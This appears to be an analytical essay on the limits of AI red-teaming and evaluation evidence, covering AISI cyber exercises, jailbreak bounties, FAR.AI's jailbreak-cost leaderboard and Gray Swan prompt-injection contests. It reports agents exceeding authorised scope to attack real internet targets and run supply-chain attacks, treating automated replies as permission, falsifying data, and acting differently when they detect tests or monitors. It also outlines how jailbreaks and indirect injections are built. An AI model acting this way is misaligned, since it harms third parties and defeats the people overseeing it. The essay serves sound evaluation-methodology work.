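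- The runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.
- In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding the limits.
- AISI had meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks, but, as OpenAI points out in its own account, nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet.

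The exercise establishes that these models could attack real targets when given open internet access and no classifiers. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. That judgment may be too quick, because AISI had not expected behaviour of this extent or severity, and some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

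For the second exercise, AISI built a simulation based on recent incidents of this kind, in which other language models generated the responses of the tools and websites. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, again with the cyber classifiers off. The model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

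The ranking of the three models is probably more informative than the percentages, although some of the gap between the models could arise because one noticed the simulation more often than another. The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. The three published figures for what sounds like one behaviour in Astra range from 0.4% to 29.2%. According to OpenAI's system card, in AISI's evaluation Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A different version of the model, different scenarios or a different definition of a completed attack might account for the gap between 12% and 29.2%.

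An agent's instructions are part of the system being tested. If an airline's live agent works from four pages of rules and the contest copy from half a page, the contestants haven't attacked the live agent, even if both use the same model and filter.

Whether the test matches deployment also depends on the people around the system. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and Help Net Security reports that Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An employee might have refused, or might have approved the request without reading it. The simulation can't show which would be more common.

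When AISI tests a model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network and its hardest range so far, both the model and the network could differ from those in a real attack. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the task easier than a real attack: the model's safeguards were off, no security staff responded, one of the Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

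AISI treats the models' results as a minimum because it thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve them. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, added that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

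According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the product had stricter safeguards against risky cybersecurity help. This is a fair objection to citing the 12 successes as the product's failure rate, but not to the test itself, because AISI wanted to know what the model can do without safeguards.

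### When nobody checks the final version

Testers need access before release so that the developer can act on their findings, but this usually means testing an unfinished system. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative" version of GPT-6 Astra. Whether that version was representative depends on what OpenAI changed afterwards, which outsiders can't easily judge. METR had a better arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI gave it both the final version and a "railfree" one, as METR states at the top of its account.

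A successful attack makes this problem worse, because the developer then changes the safeguards the testers have just examined. In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration issue prevented AISI from verifying how effective the final version was, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

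A customer who reads this knows that an earlier set of safeguards failed, but has no result from AISI on the final set. The updates may have worked, but the episode should not be counted as outside confirmation that they did. The same uncertainty can arise whenever a developer updates a model after release.

### Different inputs

Even a test on an exact copy of the production system can mislead if the testers' inputs differ from the users'. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, sets out the argument formally. For example, if testers draw 520 independent inputs from a test distribution and none leads to harm, they can be 95% confident that the rate of harm under that distribution is at most 0.57%, or about one in 174. This places no limit on the rate in production, because the harm may all come from a kind of input that is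 very rare in the test distribution and very common in production.

Suppose the airline's agent confuses passengers with each other whenever someone asks about a group booking. Group bookings make up one in 10,000 of the test inputs but 5% of real customers' questions. A test with 520 inputs would then have a 95% chance of finding nothing, and the airline could truthfully publish the limit of 0.57%. The agent would fail in 5% of conversations on the website, almost nine times that limit. Adding more inputs of the same kind would improve the test very slowly, and looking at what customers ask would take much less work.

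A tester can draw conclusions about *P* from *Q* only by assuming that the two are similar in the ways that matter. Kaur tested this assumption by comparing two widely used sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. She measured similarity in two ways, by the words used and by numerical representations of meaning. Prompts within the test sets had an average similarity of 0.18 on one measure and 0.19 on the other, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between test prompts and real queries. The two test sets were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so similar results on both would not show that either represents actual use.

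Prompts written to provoke harm predictably look unlike ordinary questions. Kaur draws only a limited conclusion from this, because her 9,089 queries represent ordinary traffic, while production traffic also includes deliberate attacks. A set of harmful prompts could be far from ordinary use but close to what real attackers send, as its designers presumably hope. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar rates of harm. The formal argument doesn't depend on the comparison, which therefore shows only that nobody should take the link between *Q* and *P* for granted.

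OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how much the inputs can matter for a single model. In a test built around difficult conversations that OpenAI's existing models had not handled well, GPT-5.5 broke the company's harassment policy in about 18% of cases. OpenAI also took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply, and estimated that 0.056% of replies might violate the same policy, roughly 1/300 of the rate in the first test.

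Both figures describe the model without its other safeguards. OpenAI calls the second method experimental and sometimes significantly biased, but the bias would have to be enormous to explain a gap this large. The lower figure describes what ordinary users encounter and does not measure what a refund fraudster could achieve.

### Models that detect a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for signs of it. Bengio and colleagues warned in their 2026 report that models were getting better at telling tests from real use, and later work gives some idea of how often models recognise a test.

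OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, with a language model imitating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Apollo Research found much higher rates in its artificial scenarios. At high reasoning effort, Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at maximum effort. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this.

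It is harder to show that awareness changes what a model does. One direct sign is that Astra sometimes wrote disproportionately less reasoning when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading. But on the replayed coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Openly expressed awareness therefore does not seem to explain Astra's better record.

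Awareness that a model did not write down might still have affected the rates above, because the calculation removes only the tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion. OpenAI also found that Astra could do more without written reasoning than earlier models and had more control over what it wrote. The rates may therefore be too low, by an unknown amount.

Apollo was cautious about its own results for this reason. It concluded that, with so much evaluation awareness and so little time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. In one scenario, for example, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a much lower rate than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100.

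Kaur explains how a system's ability to recognise tests weakens a clean result, even when the testers have used a positive control. In her example, a team's campaigns break the control, a system known to be unsafe, 90% of the time and an acceptable system 10% of the time. A failed campaign is therefore nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unsafe one. If the system under test is unsafe but recognises the test half the time and then behaves safely, the team would break it in only 45% of campaigns. A failed campaign would then be only about 1.6 times as likely with an acceptable system. If the control doesn't recognise tests, the team will still believe that the ratio is nine.

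Awareness of being tested can also make a system look worse than it is. A model that correctly concludes that it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid in production. AISI accepts that its simulation of supply-chain attacks would be notably weaker evidence if Astra attacked only when it had correctly reached that conclusion. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their permission. Behaviour that depends on a model believing it is being tested can therefore still cause harm in deployment, for example if the airline's agent cancels a real booking because it mistakes the customer for a tester.

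GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly in tests. METR, which studied the model, found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. If future models misbehave much less often, METR might become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't show whether they have, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

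### What a report should state about its target

Kaur proposes a template for reporting clean results. Among other things, it asks for the threat model, the method of attack, the success rate against a positive control, and the distance between the test inputs and each part of production traffic. It has no entry for which safeguards were running, although the difference between GPT-5.5's earlier and final configurations shows why readers need one. To apply a result to production, they need at least the following:

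- the exact version of the model, whether it is the one on sale, and what the developer changed after the test;
- which safeguards were on and which were off, including account bans, monitoring and staff, and who verified this;
- the instructions the model had, or how they differed from those in production;
- which tools and data were real, and who or what answered when the model asked for permission;
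- where the inputs came from, and what attackers and the model had been told about the test;
- how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and what the result is without those cases.

The airline could provide most of this in a paragraph. It might say that contestants attacked the version that went live on 3 March, with the same rules and reply filter, but with an invented database and no staff to approve large refunds. If contestants got the agent to reveal another passenger's booking, customers would have good reason to think the website had the same flaw on that date. Customers would learn less if the agent promised a contestant a large refund, because they still wouldn't know whether an employee would have approved it.

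## Who attacks and how hard they try

Suppose contestants attack an exact copy of the airline's agent and nobody gets it to reveal a booking. That result would be impressive if they were experienced fraudsters who had spent a month trying, and nearly worthless if they were curious passengers who gave up after ten minutes. The airline could truthfully announce "no breaks found" in either case.

A simple model shows how much the effort matters. Assume that the agent has a weakness which a capable attacker needs *T* hours to find on average, and that the chance of finding it is the same in every hour. The probability that *H* hours of attack turn up nothing is then

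*e*<sup>−*H*/*T*</sup>

An agent with a *T* of 20 hours has a 78% chance of surviving five hours of attack. An agent with a *T* of 2,000 hours would almost always survive too, so a clean result after five hours hardly separates the two. After 60 hours, the weaker agent has only a 5% chance of a clean record, while the stronger one still has a 97% chance. Attackers therefore need to fail for about three times *T* to rule out a weakness with 95% confidence. Equivalently, after *H* hours without a break, one can be 95% confident that *T* is at least about *H*/3.

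Some hours of attack are more productive than others, which the model doesn't account for. A hundred volunteers with 50 minutes each, the length of a slot at DEF CON in 2023, work 83 hours in total. If finding the leak takes three hours of connected work, none of them will find it, and many will have spent their time on the same few ideas. Two specialists with a week each work about as many hours and might well find it. So a reader needs to know who the attackers were, how long each of them worked, what they stood to gain, whether they could tell when they were getting closer, and how much of the work they automated.

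### Anyone who signs up

Kennedy and colleagues report that any adult living in the United States could enrol as a red-teamer in the 2024 pilot of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The organisers also specifically invited security professionals, lawyers and other specialists. Five organisations voluntarily submitted seven applications for testing, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues.

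Besides the meal planner and the travel adviser, the red-teamers tested a television guide that was not supposed to reveal spoilers. NIST (2025) told them that spoilers stood in for personal, proprietary or dangerous information. This made it possible to invite the general public, since a leaked spoiler harms nobody. But people may not try as hard to extract a spoiler as a thief would to extract a passport number, and a developer may not have guarded the spoiler as carefully as a passport number.

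The number of people who enrolled, 457, is a poor measure of effort because they may not all have attacked something. Annotators examined 508 dialogues from the whole pilot, which also included ordinary users and a fixed list of test questions. If all 457 had attacked one application in each of the three scenarios, they alone would have produced 1,371 dialogues. Either many of them never took part, or the annotators saw only a sample.

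After each scenario, NIST used a questionnaire to ask red-teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort a success had taken (on a five-point scale), and whether it was obvious when the application had broken its rules. The last question matters because attackers need to recognise a success before they can build on it. In NIST's published example scores, however, the index from 0 to 10 includes the answers about successful attacks but not those about effort.

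Nor did the pilot yield a success rate for the attackers. After the annotators had calibrated their judgments, they answered "yes" 49 times and "no" 218 times when asked whether an application had violated a guardrail, but these totals mix red-teamers' dialogues with everyone else's. The index scores at least separate the three kinds of testing. A higher score means more risk:

| Example application | Fixed questions | Red-teamers | Ordinary users |
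|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Only the travel adviser got its worst score from the red-teamers. The meal planner scored much worse on a list of eight questions about hamburgers and hot dogs than it did with the red-teamers. The scores concern whether the applications were valid and reliable, and they combine different questions for each kind of testing, so comparing them requires some caution. Still, telling members of the public to be adversarial evidently doesn't guarantee that they will find the worst behaviour.

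A varied crowd of attackers can still find failures, but finding none would mean little unless the organisers could also show how much the crowd had attacked the system.

### Local experts in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) chose its first group of attackers for what they knew about their own countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, looked for stereotypes in the replies of four language models. They worked once in English and once in a language of their region, without knowing which model was which. In December 2024, another 308 people from seven countries did the same online over 12 days.

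Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 replies that the experts flagged (60%) and 1,887 of the 3,104 that the online participants flagged (61%). The experts averaged about 25 accepted failures each in half a day, while the online participants averaged about six each in 12 days. The online participants could come and go as they liked, and many of them probably did little. By number of participants, the online event was almost six times as large as the in-person one, but it produced only 1.4 times as many accepted failures.

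The scoring rules also shaped what people did. A failure earned three points if it took one prompt, two if it took two, and one if it took three. The organisers urged participants not to go beyond three prompts because they wanted short examples that they could later turn into an automatic test. Of the experts' accepted failures, 86.1% took only one prompt. This shows that stereotypes were easy to bring out, but the percentage also reflects the scoring, which gave participants a good reason to abandon slow conversations.

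IMDA told participants to behave like ordinary users and avoid anything resembling hacking. That was the right choice for finding out whether people in Asia meet these stereotypes in everyday use. But because there were no determined attackers, a model's good results in Singapore don't show that it could withstand one.

Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the experts' accepted failures and English for 30.6%. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the experts' command of the languages affected the split. People may be more inventive in their first language. Either way, a team that worked only in English would have missed most of these failures.

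The challenge has since tested something closer to the airline's problem. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether applications built on language models leak data. Darshini Ramiah of IMDA warned in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that guardrails which seem robust in English can fail when users switch to another language, another script or local slang. An airline that flies to Bangkok would learn little from a contest held in English about whether its guardrails work with Thai-speaking customers, however good the contestants were.

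### Paying strangers to break a safeguard

These participants had little reason to spend weeks on a single problem. Anthropic tried to give people a reason by offering money to anyone who could defeat its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that screen a model's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains these filters on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

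*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and nobody succeeded. If their hours were interchangeable, the rule above would put the average effort needed at 1,000 hours or more.

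The prototype they attacked refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so Anthropic revised it. In February 2025 it put the new version online for a week and invited the public to attack it, with eight questions to get through. Anthropic counted 339 participants and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

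The two results don't show that the revision weakened the safeguard, though it may have. If both versions were equally strong and a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours on average, the bounty hunters would have had a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours, even though the public could break the safeguard in a week.

The prize money probably affected who took part. The $55,000 comes to about $15 for each hour the public spent, and most participants got nothing. A professional who charges $200 an hour could justify 75 hours of work for a guaranteed $15,000, but only seven or eight for a one-in-ten chance of it. Prizes like these therefore suit enthusiasts and people who already have a promising method. They are less likely to attract professionals who would have to start from nothing, or criminals who expect to earn more by keeping their method secret.

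Anthropic started using the classifiers with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a successor that uses less compute. They report that in 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is good news about the newer system, but the statistical guarantee is weaker than the first bounty's, because 1,700 hours without such an attack imply only that finding one takes about 570 hours or more on average.

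### Hours until an expert gets in

A commissioner can also hire professionals to break safeguards and measure how long they take. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said his team had found jailbreaks in every system it tested (Davies, 2025). The work took about five hours for help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 was six hours.

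Recording how long a system took to break is more useful than recording only that it broke, because the times can differ even if every system breaks. Davies also found that a model's general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. He concluded that developers had made their models safer by working on the safeguards, and that smarter models do not become resistant on their own. A buyer therefore can't infer from a model's high mathematics scores that it will be hard to break.

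But one team's time could easily have been much shorter or longer by chance. If the chance of success stayed constant over time, a break after six hours would be compatible with a true average anywhere from under two hours to more than 230, at 95% confidence. Small differences between models are therefore very weak evidence that one is stronger. An increase from ten minutes to seven hours is harder to attribute to luck, because if the two versions were equally strong, the second time would be at least 42 times the first in only about one pair in 43. This comparison still needs some caution, since these were the models that had improved most noticeably.

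The time needed to break a system also depends on who is attacking it. A team that has spent years breaking earlier safeguards already has methods and software, and the published time counts only its work on the new system. A task that takes such a team six hours might take a newcomer six months. A published time is hard to interpret without the number of people, their previous experience with similar systems, and the tools they used.

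Knowing how to attack a model is different from knowing the subject being tested. A virologist can judge whether an answer would help someone grow a virus but may not know how to get past a filter, and a skilled jailbreaker may get past it but be unable to tell that the answer is nonsense. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI chose outside testers for GPT-4 with natural science and cybersecurity among its priorities, while for the image generator DALL·E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. The type of access also affects how testers work, because an API lets them automate attacks, whereas the consumer product steers them towards the way people normally use it.

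If a team like Davies's ever fails to break a system, its record will serve as a kind of positive control, because people who have broken every previous system would probably have broken this one if it were no more secure than the others. A crowd assembled for the occasion has no such record, so its failure may be evidence only about the crowd.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measured effort in dollars. For its July 2026 leaderboard, it used a program to attack four developers' main models and look for universal jailbreaks. It defined these as attacks that succeed on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

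For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of known attacks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. They first tested every combination on eight harmful requests in each area. Combinations that succeeded on at least half moved on to 24 new requests, and those that passed that stage moved on to the full set of 72. Testing in stages saved a great deal of money because most combinations failed the first stage.

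| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |
| Estimated cost of finding the first one, median of the five areas | $164 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

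The difference between the first two rows shows how much one red-teamer's experience mattered. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the guided ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 1.8% and 46%. The red-teamer had the same building blocks as the program and did not tailor the choice to any particular model. A commissioner who paid only for the random search would have underestimated a skilled attacker's success rate by a factor of 12 for Grok and about 26 for Gemini.

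The two rows of prices answer different questions. The $58 is the money spent on Grok 4.5 divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and some of the 63 were close relatives of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend on finding a first one, roughly as

*price of one attempt × attempts needed to test a combination × combinations tried before one works*

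with a correction for near-duplicates. The answer depends heavily on how the attacker goes about it. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber area, the estimate is $206 for someone who screens combinations cheaply first and $954 for someone who tests each one in full. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), has $24 for the same model and area.

FAR.AI also claims more in the announcement than the research supports. It says $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested. But Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one area, and neither search found one that worked on Grok 4.5 in biology. FAR.AI's "over a hundredfold" gap between models compares the $58 average with the $14,200 estimate, which come from different formulas. With the same formula for both, the gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest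 models is still at least 87-fold at the median, and the order of the models stayed the same however Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions.

#### What the $14,200 means

The $14,200 figure is not the amount FAR.AI spent trying unsuccessfully to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If it were, the rule for hours without a jailbreak would also apply to dollars, and we could conclude only, at 95% confidence, that a jailbreak costs at least a third of that amount on average, or about $4,700.

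Timm and colleagues have already divided by three, so doing it again would be a mistake. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that no more than about three in 1,000 do, and that an attacker would have to test at least 333 on average. The $14,200 is this lower bound converted into dollars. It is the same for every model and area in which the search found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't show which of those safeguards is strongest.

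Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 if a jailbreak exists. This is a little too strong, because the calculation is about the average attacker and some attackers are lucky. If the average were exactly $14,200, about 7% of attackers would succeed within their first $1,000.

The more serious limitation is that the bound covers only attackers who search as FAR.AI did. All 1,500 attacks were static: the program chose each one in advance and did not adjust it to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out methods that learn from each reply because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust systems, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. In 2026 Davies and colleagues reported that one such method had found universal jailbreaks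 for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers without human help.

Two kinds of effort produced different results on GPT-5.5. FAR.AI also ran its 1,500 attacks against this model, in the week of 29 June, and found no universal jailbreak. AISI's experts had found one in six hours that spring. OpenAI had updated its safeguards in the meantime and may have fixed the vulnerability, so the results don't contradict each other. But FAR.AI's result alone couldn't show how long a skilled team would need to find a universal jailbreak.

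FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and it is most useful when read that way. If a model breaks under attacks that cost a few hundred dollars and that other models resist, it has a problem, regardless of what else a more sophisticated search might find. Because all the models faced the same attacks and automatic judges, comparing them is much fairer than comparing results from separate contests.

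#### Whether the price is high enough

A price is useful to a commissioner because they can compare it with what the attacker hopes to gain. FAR.AI warns that its figures aren't market prices and assume an attacker who already has its software, but the airline could still make a rough comparison. If a method for extracting bookings costs $5,000 to find and each booking is worth $10 to a fraudster, the fraudster breaks even after 500 bookings. The airline's monitoring has to detect the leak well before then.

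The same price would not deter a stalker who wants one person's itinerary badly enough. The stalker also has to target the airline that holds the booking, even if a rival airline's agent is weaker, whereas someone who wants instructions for a weapon can try other models until a weak one answers. FAR.AI's argument that security depends on the weakest available model is therefore convincing for weapons but mostly irrelevant to the airline.

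## How a break is counted and when rates can be compared

In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan invited the public to make AI agents break their rules. AISI and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sponsored the competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the 44 simulated deployments, each with an agent, a goal for the attacker and criteria for success. The agents ran on 22 language models. Almost 2,000 people competed over a month for $171,800 in prizes, without knowing which model they were attacking.

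One agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. Its written rules barred it from looking up anyone except the current user, and contestants had to make it reveal another person's records. The airline's agent is nearly the same, with passengers instead of patients.

An AI judge gave a quick verdict on each submission, and human experts from AISI settled appeals that needed a closer look. The appeals probably corrected missed breaks better than wrongly credited ones, because contestants won prizes for breaks. They had good reason to contest a verdict of "no break" but no reason to report an undeserved success.

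### Three success rates from one contest

Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 breaks. The same month of attacks produced three very different headline figures:

| Unit | Success rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 3.4% | How often did a single attempt work? |
| Sessions | 12.7% | How often did a session with an agent produce a break? |
| Target behaviours | 100% | For how many of the forbidden outcomes did anyone succeed? |

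All three are correct, so a company could quote the first to reassure its customers and a critic could quote the last. If no session contained more than one break, the figures imply about 490,000 sessions with three or four attempts in each. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan gives another figure, one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%.

The 62,000 breaks represent fewer than 62,000 distinct weaknesses. Some of the prize money depended on the number of breaks, so contestants had a reason to reuse an attack that worked. The breaks in such contests also differ greatly in severity, but a simple tally counts them equally. Gray Swan interviewed a contestant whose favourite task was to make a finance agent explain why cereal is a soup, which would count as much as leaking a medical record.

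The session rate also depended on how people attacked. In a direct attack, the contestant talked to the agent. In an indirect attack (indirect prompt injection), the contestant hid instructions in something the agent would read while working, such as an email or a web page. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%.

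If the overall rate of 12.7% is the weighted average of the direct and indirect rates, about a third of the sessions were indirect. Had two-thirds been indirect, the overall rate would have been about 20% with the same agents. An airline whose agent only chats with customers should look at the direct rate, which was 7.8% for leaks of confidential information. If the agent also reads documents that customers send, the airline needs the indirect rate as well.

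The organisers then picked 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke their rules on between 20% and 60% of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models came close to 100%, and the two from outside the contest were also vulnerable. These rates are much higher than those in the contest, partly because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

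### What newer contests found

The models from 2025 are now old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models, using only indirect attacks. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

Contestants could try an attack, look at the agent's reply, and decide whether to submit the attempt for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 were breaks. Breaks were therefore 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. The break rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

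In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contests with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website of its test results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in November's contest and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per attempt. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 contestants, about a quarter, broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each, so the 2.8% rate doesn't represent the typical contestant or the skilled ones.

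The rates of 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8% can't show that agents have become slightly safer since 2025, because the three contests had different models, tasks and attackers. The middle one also excluded direct attacks and usually required concealment. The definition of an attempt varied too. Gray Swan counted each user message as an attempt in November, while Dziemian and colleagues counted each chat.

The share of behaviours elicited does not give a clean trend either. Contestants elicited every target behaviour in 2025, but only 13 of 37 from Claude Opus 4.5 in the later contest. The drop might reflect real progress, but it might also reflect fewer attempts. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, whereas the models in 2025 faced an average of about 82,000 each, and more attempts can only increase the number of behaviours elicited.

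The break rate also depends on how many times an attack must succeed to count. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. In another contest, Gray Swan counted an attack only if it worked in all of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed. This strict rule is useful for finding weaknesses that an attacker could exploit reliably. A rule that counts a single success is more relevant to the airline, because one successful attack is enough to leak a booking.

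*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that attackers in the later contest broke every model at least once, but broke some far more often than others.

### What the rate is supposed to estimate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teamers often compare success rates that measure different things. This is like comparing the share of patients alive two years after a new treatment with the share alive three years after the old one. A success rate is an estimate of an underlying quantity, such as the probability that a certain kind of attacker achieves a certain kind of goal. Two rates are comparable if they estimate matching quantities and both measurements are valid.

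The threat model defines the quantity to be estimated. In their version, it has to specify what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue and in what proportions, and what resources, information and other constraints they have. For the airline, the quantity could be the probability that a fraudster with one account and 20 messages gets the agent to show a stranger's booking, whereas "the attack success rate of the agent" is too vague to estimate.

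Dziemian and colleagues note that their attackers could read the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information that real attackers usually lack. They also warn that effort was uneven across models, so the rates shouldn't be taken as measures of security in real deployments. They call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, but that is doubtful. Most attempts in an open contest don't come from its best attackers, and a skilled person with the same information could well succeed more often than the average attempt.

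VentureBeat describes two developers' figures that measure different things. One is a score for resisting known attacks on one type of product. The other is the success rate per attempt in 129 browser environments against an adaptive attacker. A buyer learns almost nothing about which product is safer by comparing them.

### Repeated attempts

The number of tries is the easiest part of a threat model to overlook. If each try has the same probability *p* of success and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is

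1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

With a 1% chance per try, an attacker who tries 392 times succeeds with a probability of 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison of two automated attack methods on a Llama 2 model. The first method had a success rate of 89% and the second 31%. But the first produced 392 replies to each harmful request (eight under each of 49 settings) and selected the most promising one, while the second produced only one. Some of the gap must come from the extra tries, but the published rates aren't enough to work out how much.

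To test repetition alone, they also sent another Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests, 50 times each, with no attack method and at a setting that makes replies vary a lot. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the study that the requests came from, asking once worked for 31%, and the best of 17 attack methods worked for 88%. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that anyone announcing a new attack should first show that it works better than repeating the request.

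The formula can also exaggerate the effect of repetition, because real tries rarely have equal chances of success. Suppose two agents each have 100 forbidden outcomes. The first has a 2% chance of producing each outcome every time an attacker tries for it. The second always produces two of the outcomes and never produces the other 98. Attackers succeed in 2% of tries on average against both agents, but after 100 tries at each outcome, they will have obtained about 87 outcomes from the first agent and only two from the second.

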